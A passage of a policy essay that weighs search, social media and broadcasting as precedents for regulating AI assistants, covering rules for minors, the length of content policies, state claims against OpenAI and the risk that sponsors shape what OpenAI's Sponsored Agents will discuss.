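All three precedents predict stricter treatment of minors, so the fact that this prediction came true is no reason to prefer search. The search precedent was more accurate than the other two about advertisers, but less accurate than the social media precedent about whether restrictions last.

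Carozza and Nossel (2025) argue in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* that social media is a useful precedent for AI assistants. They say scandals over elections, mental health and ethnic violence forced platforms to take safety more seriously. They contrast Meta's roughly 80 pages of rules for posts with its policy of just over three pages for Meta AI and OpenAI's guidelines of just over 1,000 words. Their argument implies that assistants' rulebooks will grow and that companies will add appeals and outside oversight. Both sit on the Oversight Board, which provides that kind of oversight to Meta, and their comparison leaves out OpenAI's far longer Model Spec. But they also report that Meta has scaled back its moderation of posts about immigration and transgender identity. That change resembles the loosening of assistants' rules more than anything in search does.

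Lawyers already treat social media as the precedent. According to Bernard and Hendrix, many of the eight states' claims against OpenAI resemble claims that Meta had settled in August. Those claims concern how a product holds people's attention, and the history of search offers little guidance on that.

Broadcasting is the most worrying precedent for advertising. In 1959 the American Gas Association sponsored a CBS drama about the Nuremberg trials, and the network cut references to the use of gas in the Holocaust. A sponsor could demand that because it was paying for the whole programme, whereas a search advertiser pays only for a space beside the results. Ordinary ChatGPT ads are like search ads, but OpenAI's Sponsored Agents are closer to a sponsored programme. If advertisers start to decide what an assistant won't discuss, it will probably happen first in Sponsored Agents.
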